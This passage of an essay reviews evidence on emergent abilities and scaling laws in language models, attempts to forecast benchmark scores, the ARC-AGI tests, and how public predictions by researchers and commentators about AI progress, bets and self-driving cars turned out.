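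These results support the argument, but four models are very few for judging the shape of a curve. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a smooth line through the points could easily hide a jump between those two.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of Wei's examples. Only four of its 39 preferred scoring rules produced emergent abilities in a list that Wei had compiled by hand, and two rules accounted for over 92% of the cases. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit for a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The 92% would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway. But the researchers also rescored some tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump. They used the Brier score, which gives credit for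 putting more probability on the right option, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a strict cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect by requiring a network to identify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules produced all the jumps on Wei's list.

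Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should lead readers to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, described their work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Their results don't support that claim, because a smooth curve for four-digit addition doesn't show which measurements to extend to predict much broader competence, or when a company will train a system that has it.

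### Whole answers matter

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was improving in small models while accuracy was still close to chance. They accepted that strict scoring might hide gradual progress, but they did not think it fully explained the jumps. They could not tell from the smooth loss where accuracy would start to rise, and accuracy also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

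Schaeffer has a good answer to the point about choosing. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 24% to the right option and 26% to a wrong one, and a slightly larger model reverses these numbers. The score on that question goes from zero to one. If the probabilities are this close on many questions, a small improvement in the model can change the scores on a large part of the test.

But people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer goes wrong even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are correct. In the table above, a model that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy per token makes only 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but its share of usable answers rises from 11% to 60%. That gain in usefulness is as real as the smooth improvement in per-token accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want. Their argument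 weakens the claim that the jumps are unpredictable more than the claim that they are real, because someone who had measured the smooth curve could have predicted the steep one.

Partial credit can also be misleading. A model that has learned only that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits, and often starts with 1, will get some tokens right without being able to add. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) objects more generally that emergence is about new capabilities, and that no scoring rule can settle whether a network has acquired one. The only sure way to tell is to find out what has changed inside the network. A network may also learn several things at different sizes, so each appears abruptly while the average looks smooth.

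Examples in the prompt also make it harder to tell whether an ability has emerged. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the view that many supposed abilities are one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, which larger models do better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends removing the examples, varying the wording and using a continuous score before claiming that an ability has emerged. A model that passes only with examples may have acquired a general skill at copying patterns rather than the skill the test is named after.

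### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI found that some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each of the three main models about every 43 billion tokens and tested each copy on 12 benchmarks.

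Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. This explains why abilities appear at such different parameter counts. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on MMLU because it had trained on more and better text.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The threshold was almost the same for all four, even though the tests are so different and span two languages. Du and colleagues suggest that these four are harder than the others.

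Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the right option. That score also stayed flat until the same loss, then began to rise. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but they showed that it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. On MMLU, the models did not get below 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

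Du and colleagues think the same problem affects Schaeffer's BIG-Bench results. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, so the smooth improvement among smaller models was not progress at the tasks. They had to infer from a graph how Schaeffer had calculated the scores, so this criticism is less certain than their own measurements.

The threshold is an obstacle to forecasting because, if scores are at chance on either kind of scale, someone looking only at those scores has no trend to extrapolate. But the curves in Du's experiments bend abruptly at the threshold and then climb gradually. MMLU scores did not leap from 25% to 60% at a single point.

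The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Nobody can find a threshold until some model has crossed it. Once one has, a developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute another model of the same kind will need to cross it.

### The same training, different results

Chance can also make abilities look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks trained to add and then tested on longer numbers than they saw in training. The researchers trained many copies that differed only in their random starting values. Some copies learned to handle longer numbers and others did not, with few in between. To rule out strict scoring as the cause, they measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. The results still fell into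 two groups.

This matters because developers usually train only one large model of each size. Suppose the chance of learning a method rises steadily from 10% to 90% as models grow. With one model per size, a developer might see two failures and then two successes, and the apparent threshold would depend partly on luck. Even with a perfect theory of scaling, the developer could then predict only the odds that a model would have an ability.

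Other researchers have seen abrupt changes during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including vocabulary and word length, changed sharply at the same time. These networks are far smaller than commercial models, so it is unclear how much they have in common with GPT-4. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say in general which changes in behaviour reflect a new mechanism inside the model.

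### Predicting a score from smaller models

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to forecast an ability before a large training run finished. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after training began, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

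It then tried to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in the language Python. The method was to measure how often smaller models solved each problem over many attempts, and fit this formula:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. For example, suppose a small model solves a problem once in 400 attempts, so −log(pass rate) is about 6. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that number by 0.6, the pass rate rises from 0.25% to 2.7%, then 12%, then 27%. On a test with one attempt per problem, the small model would almost certainly have scored zero. OpenAI measured rare successes, which let it extrapolate a curve that would otherwise look like a sudden jump.

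OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. To predict GPT-4's results, it used only models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the other five were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI did not state the size of any of these errors, and it published a graph for only one group, where the prediction succeeded.

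This is strong evidence that some coding scores are predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute. But the method only works if every model solves every problem at least once, given enough attempts. It can't be used where smaller models never succeed, which is where an emergent ability would be hardest to foresee. OpenAI also gave no comparable forecast for GPT-4's most famous result, its score on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in about the bottom 10%.

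Most researchers cannot train a series of models just to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 models that other people had already released. They took the scores of 77 models on common benchmarks and looked for a few underlying capabilities that would account for them. One general capability explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. Within a family of models, the general capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

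S = θ × log(C) + ν

S is capability, and the constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a harder task from these capabilities.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reports that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve that could be predicted from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the smallest version. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Having many models helped, because an apparent jump between two models of very different ability may turn out to be a gradual rise when models in between are included.

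The GPT-4 result is a limited forecast because Ruan and colleagues started from the model's scores on simpler benchmarks, which were available only after OpenAI had trained it. They had to use these scores because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute. They showed how to predict a model's score on a harder test from its scores on simpler benchmarks. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer must also predict the simpler scores, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues did publish their fitted curves in advance so that others could check them against later models, which is a better test than fitting curves to known results.

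*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Charlie Snell and colleagues, deals with the hard case in which all the available models still perform at chance. The researchers trained these models further on examples of the task, and some began to succeed. With more examples, even weaker models succeeded. The researchers used this trend to estimate how capable a model would have to be to succeed without the extra training. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would rise above chance. That range is useful, but it would not have covered the step from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to the 175-billion-parameter version, which used 13 times as much compute.

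Each of these methods worked on tasks its inventors had chosen. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined a wider set of existing results and found that scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also produce a completely different trend. A close fit on a few benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well the method will work on another.

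Multiple-choice tests show one reason for this. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and other colleagues, points out that the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. If the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 30%, but that of one wrong option rises from 15% to 40%, the model still gets the question wrong. A forecaster would have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options will change, and a scaling law for average loss doesn't provide that information.

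### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected examples. One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to make a bet. A man might accept a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $20, and happen to win. It was a bad bet, but larger models were more likely to call it a good one because it had turned out well. The worked examples in the prompt encourage this mistake, since in all of them the good bets win and the bad ones lose.

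OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on this task. Google researchers had already seen similar reversals with PaLM. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022) tested it on 11 tasks from the contest. Scores on six fell and then recovered at the largest scale, while four kept getting worse. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models can pick up the misleading pattern, but only larger ones can ignore it.

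TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, may be another example. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat the misconceptions. On a multiple-choice version, however, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance, while smaller versions did no better than guessing. The change of format makes this a weaker example than Hindsight Neglect.

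Trend extrapolation gets even the direction of change wrong on such tasks. In 2022, someone with good data on Hindsight Neglect from several sizes of model could have predicted with some confidence, but wrongly, that GPT-4 would do worse than GPT-3. Forecasters also cannot assume that every decline will reverse, since four of the 11 did not.

### When the training method changes

All these methods assume that developers keep training models in much the same way. From 2024 developers added reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning rewards a language model for reaching correct answers after writing out a long series of steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying this training to a model that had already learned to predict text. The model's average score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

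DeepSeek saw the score climb steadily over thousands of training steps. Someone who compared only the models before and after training would have seen a jump of 55 points with no change in the number of parameters. No one could have forecast the gain from a scaling law for predicting text, because the extra compute went into a different kind of training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the abilities of reasoning models separately and describes a shift from carrying out individual steps to planning a strategy. A rising score alone does not establish that the models' way of solving problems has changed like this.

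Forecasters can sometimes account for a new technique once it exists. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict the gains that stronger models would get from writing out their steps and from taking the most common of several answers. But they could not estimate the effect of a technique that nobody had tried. Reasoning training therefore resembles Minerva more than it does the smooth curves in Schaeffer's paper.

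### Abilities nobody had tested for

Even a perfect method for forecasting benchmark scores would cover only abilities that have a benchmark. Ganguli and colleagues noted that people can type anything into a language model, so whole areas of competence may remain unknown until someone happens to test them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject with the right messages.

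Ganguli's team also asked language models to recommend things to people, which nobody had designed them to do. Larger models did this better, with very little help. The improvement was gradual, but it was still a surprise because nobody could have reported it until the team thought of a test.

The evidence supports this kind of surprise best, and better scoring rules can't remove it. The case for sudden change is weaker. Some scores start to rise abruptly even with continuous scoring, but many of the famous jumps look gradual when researchers test more models, ask more questions or give credit for partial success. These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether abilities arrive earlier than expected. The best evidence on that is still the record of dated forecasts, such as those for MATH and MMLU.

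## 2022 to 2026: claims that scaling had stalled, and claims that ran ahead

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest gave ranges for scores on named tests. Most of the public argument about scaling was less precise. A well-known scientist or writer would say that machines could never do something, or would do it within five years, usually without giving a probability. A few of these claims were still specific enough to check.

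### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published the most famous claim that scaling had stalled, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He had already written in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that the field "may well be approaching a wall". The 2022 essay makes a weaker claim than its title. Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits, and named toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense as measures on which larger models had begun to falter.

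In one of his examples, GPT-3 continued a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice by writing that the person drank it and died. In another, a later OpenAI system wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. He also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, in which a program built on hand-written symbolic rules outscored the best neural network by about three to one.

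The claim about reasoning failed quickly. Google published Minerva's results three months after the essay, and GPT-4 passed the simulated bar exam the following year. The claim about invented facts has held up much better. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions on PersonQA, an internal test about public figures, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that chatbots made up, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued hundreds of examples.

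Scale may not be the main cause of hallucination. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Marcus was still right that making models bigger would not by itself make them trustworthy.

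He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The essay does argue that, but it is a much safer claim than the one about faltering measures, because it can't be proved wrong until somebody builds an AGI. In May 2022 he made a more testable prediction when he challenged Elon Musk to a $100,000 bet that no AI would manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably answering questions about a novel. Musk did not take the bet.

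### The object on the table

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. Everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as "GPT 5000".

ChatGPT could answer the question by the end of the year. Its underlying model had trained on text and code, without pictures, so LeCun was wrong about what such a model could learn. He probably assumed, mistakenly, that a model can learn a fact only from text that states it. Stories often describe waiters carrying trays and cargo shifting with a ship, and a network can predict these stories better if it represents some things as resting on others. The interview also put his example into text, but that doesn't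 explain why models answer correctly about other objects.

LeCun and Marcus disagree about what current systems lack, though they are often grouped together. In the same interview, LeCun said that intelligence may well be "just statistics", and he wanted machines to learn about the world by predicting video. He objects to relying on text, which he thinks contains a tiny part of what a mind needs to know. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours because she already knows how objects behave.

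He has kept this position. In a May 2025 interview quoted by Language Log in *AMI not AGI?*, he said that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models work well in two domains where reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols, but would never manage everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he argued for "world models", systems that predict the results of their own actions. None of these later statements includes a test as clear as the one about the object on the table.

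### Two bets

ChatGPT earned a D on a labour economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In January 2023, in *AI Bet!*, Caplan announced a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. He was doubtful because he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise.

Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, the fourth-highest mark in the class and above the 60 needed for an A (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even chance of an A or a B by 2029. He wondered whether his blog post about the first attempt had entered the training data, so he tried GPT-4 on an exam for a new course. It got the top score (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

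On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks on the two questions about what named authors had argued. It got 21 points out of 40 on the other four true-or-false questions, including 3 out of 10 for a basic application of supply and demand. A sceptic could fairly say that it was better at recalling economics than at applying it.

Caplan did not concede at once, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded GPT-4's answers himself, gave them an A by a modest margin, and was not sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. A system that gets an A four times out of five has only a 66% chance of getting at least five As in six exams. But the bet had nearly six years left, and Caplan admitted that he had been wrong to rely on base rates. One of his readers had warned him against this, because someone who always predicts "no" will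 be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a raven, a key and a woman, but it often put the key in the wrong place. Scott Alexander, who graded the AI Impacts milestones, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that this would be fixed by 1 June 2025. The best available model would produce ten images for each of five prompts, such as a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Vitor thought the failures were fundamental because, in his view, such systems had no internal model of what the words described.

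After three months, Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. The people running it for him could not make pictures of humans, so they had replaced the humans with robots. Vitor and other readers objected to this change and to some of Alexander's judgements about details, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he again announced that he had won, this time with the image generator OpenAI had added to GPT-4o that March, and reported that Vitor agreed.

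Alexander was therefore right, but much later than he had first thought, and only about two months before the bet's deadline. The outcome does not establish the claim in his original post's title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. GPT-4o's image generator works differently from DALL-E 2, so better design may have contributed as much as size.

### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the sceptics got support from inside the industry. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining (the initial training to predict text) had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied online that "there is no wall".

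OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and published its scores beside those of GPT-4o, an older general model, and o3-mini, a small, much cheaper model trained for reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

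A larger pretraining run still improved a model's results on every test in the table, but by far less than reasoning training did, and at a much higher price. The disappointment was also compatible with the scaling laws, which predict only a small fall in loss from each tenfold increase in compute. Nobody had shown that each such increase would feel as large to users as the last.

OpenAI had already released o1, its first model with reasoning training, in September 2024, before newspapers wrote about scaling hitting a wall. It solved 74% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's graphs showed accuracy rising with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the logarithm of the compute spent on each answer, which gave developers two new things to scale.

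AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that opened on 30 November 2024, during the debate over whether scaling had stalled. Three weeks later OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. The new score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. However, the score was self-reported, and OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems.

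The reports were accurate about pretraining, but readers who took them to mean that AI was about to stall were wrong. A prediction in November 2024 that the next GPT would disappoint would have been correct, but almost no help in predicting what models could do a year later.

### A test built to resist memory

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had already argued in 2019 that a high score proves little if a developer can reach it by giving the system more practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task in his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary training. The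 tasks need only ideas that young children have, such as objects and symmetry.

Scores on the test stayed low for five years. In the first contest, in 2020, the winner scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored zero, and four years later GPT-4o scored about 5%. The leading entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training its network further on each new task's examples.

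In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI test within the leaderboard's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on most of the test's public practice tasks. François Chollet, who created the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and said people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He also said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He predicted that it might score below 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person would score above 95%.

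The first half of that forecast was right. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. People did less well than he had predicted, averaging about 60%, though at least two testers solved each task. Progress then resumed, and OpenAI announced a score of 52.9% in December 2025. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* still reported that language models were below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and inferred that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are unrelated.

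By then Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation suspected that developers had found a way round both versions of its test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a method in which a model generates many similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, until almost any new puzzle resembles one it has practised. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test in the prompt.

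The third version is a set of small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced that it would require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. The hidden games differ deliberately from the public ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

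A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%. The ratio is capped at 1.15 so that a lucky shortcut cannot dominate the score, and later levels count for more. Evaluators stop a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. A system that finishes only the first of five levels in every game scores about 0.27% if it does so just before the cutoff, and 6.7% if it does so at human speed.

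At the launch in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation says that humans can solve every game, but it tried each game on ten people and kept the games that at least two of them finished, so an average person would not finish them all.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

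The second figure spread widely beside a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. It also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the first. OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official set-up made its models look worse than they were. The complaint has some merit, since human players remember what they were just thinking. But memory between moves can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because the 62.7% came from the harness without it.

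The result is hard to explain as recall, though outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI trained on similar games. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels and wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it a "meaningful step change" in a comment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Chollet now accepts that models with reasoning training have some fluid intelligence, though he saw none in earlier language models. He still defines AGI as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human. He also maintains that pretraining alone yields memory and interpolation, and *ARC-AGI-3* supports this by noting that models without reasoning still do poorly on the original 2019 test.

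The paper also claims that reasoning models work only where they have enough knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, and that machines that can adapt very efficiently to produce new ideas are "still well outside our reach". Astra's score came less than five months after that revision of the paper. The score removed the best evidence for the claim about efficiency, but it does not refute the claim about new ideas, which no grid game measures. In 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That rule can be checked, but it allows him to respond with another test whenever AI beats one.

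### Puzzles meant to expose pattern matching

Other researchers took tests that models already passed and changed them slightly. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made 50 versions of each of 100 school-level word problems by changing the names and numbers. A system that understands the problem should do equally well on all of them. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, but the strongest hardly changed, with GPT-4o going from 95.2% to 94.9%.

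Mirzadeh and colleagues then added an irrelevant detail to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% on such questions and o1-preview's to 77.4%, while the weakest models lost up to 65 percentage points. The researchers concluded that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

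Desi Ivanova, a statistician at Oxford, and two co-authors replied that chance would produce much of the variation in the first experiment. The score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% will vary by about four points either way between sets of 100 questions. The templates also tended to produce larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. The drop in the kiwi experiment is too large to be chance. But the study did not compare the models with people, and a pupil who has learned that every number in a word problem matters would make the same mistake. The model with reasoning training also lost only about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o, which is odd if the failure is fundamental.

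In Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

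Models with reasoning training did no better than ordinary models on the easiest puzzles, but clearly better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, this failure came at around ten disks. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not improve their results.

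Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, answered within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude. He later explained that it began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points were good. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers had counted the models as failing them. Models could also write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with many more disks than they could manage when listing each move.

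Small errors explain part of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will complete the 127 moves for seven disks 88% of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time. Schaeffer made the same argument about long answers. Length is not the only factor, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet failed a river crossing that takes 11. Familiarity probably matters too, since the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks.

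Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they gave the method to a small language model without reasoning training, asked it for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. The model needed a program around it, so both sides can cite the result. But the result does rule out the view that the puzzle exposed a limit on what such networks can contribute to a long calculation.

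### Whose victory was reasoning training?

Enthusiasts see o1 and its successors as a continuation of the earlier approach, because the network is still a transformer, its abilities still come from training, and nobody wrote rules of logic into it. It also relies on search and learning, as Sutton had recommended in 2019. Sceptics answer that the industry changed course because scaling had stopped working. Chollet considers reasoning at the time of answering a separate paradigm. In 2025 Marcus wrote that o3 had "accidentally vindicated" him, because it does better when it can run computer code, and code is symbol manipulation.

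These models still mostly qualify as pattern-recognition systems because they learn from examples, which are their own successful attempts, though a program written by people often decides which attempts succeeded. The step from GPT-4o to o1 changed the training method, so it was not scaling, but the later increases in reinforcement learning were. The claim that bigger pretrained models would be enough has therefore done badly since 2024. The claim that engineers would have to build in symbolic machinery by hand has also done badly, at least on the tests that sceptics chose.

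In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether reasoning training gives models new abilities. They let models answer each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models with reasoning training did better with one attempt, but the original models often solved more problems when given a few hundred. This suggests that the training mostly made good reasoning more frequent instead of creating it, which would mean that pretraining had supplied more than its disappointing scores indicated. Researchers at Nvidia disagreed. When they ran the reinforcement learning for much longer, their model solved problems that the original never solved in any number of tries. The answer may depend on how much of this training a model gets.

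### Radiologists, robotaxis and code

Optimists have also been wrong, mostly about work. The political writer Richard Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would get better very fast was clearly correct, but he is still waiting to see it transform the world, as was also predicted.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, made the classic premature forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Marcus noted in Nautilus in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the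 timing but not the direction.

Five years was too short even for interpreting images. Regulators had approved hundreds of programs by 2025, but most look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan. When researchers gave 50 difficult cases to general models that September, GPT-5 diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 83% for qualified radiologists. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% two months later, so this comparison is quickly becoming outdated. The forecast about jobs also failed because radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising doctors and talking to patients.

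Forecasts for self-driving cars failed repeatedly:

| Who, and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A taxi service with cars that have no steering wheel, in 2021 | No such service; the company it had funded to build the system closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still gave almost all rides in 2021 |
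| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive that year |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

These companies had something to sell, so their dates may reflect marketing more than honest expectations. The technology did arrive in some places. By April 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars.

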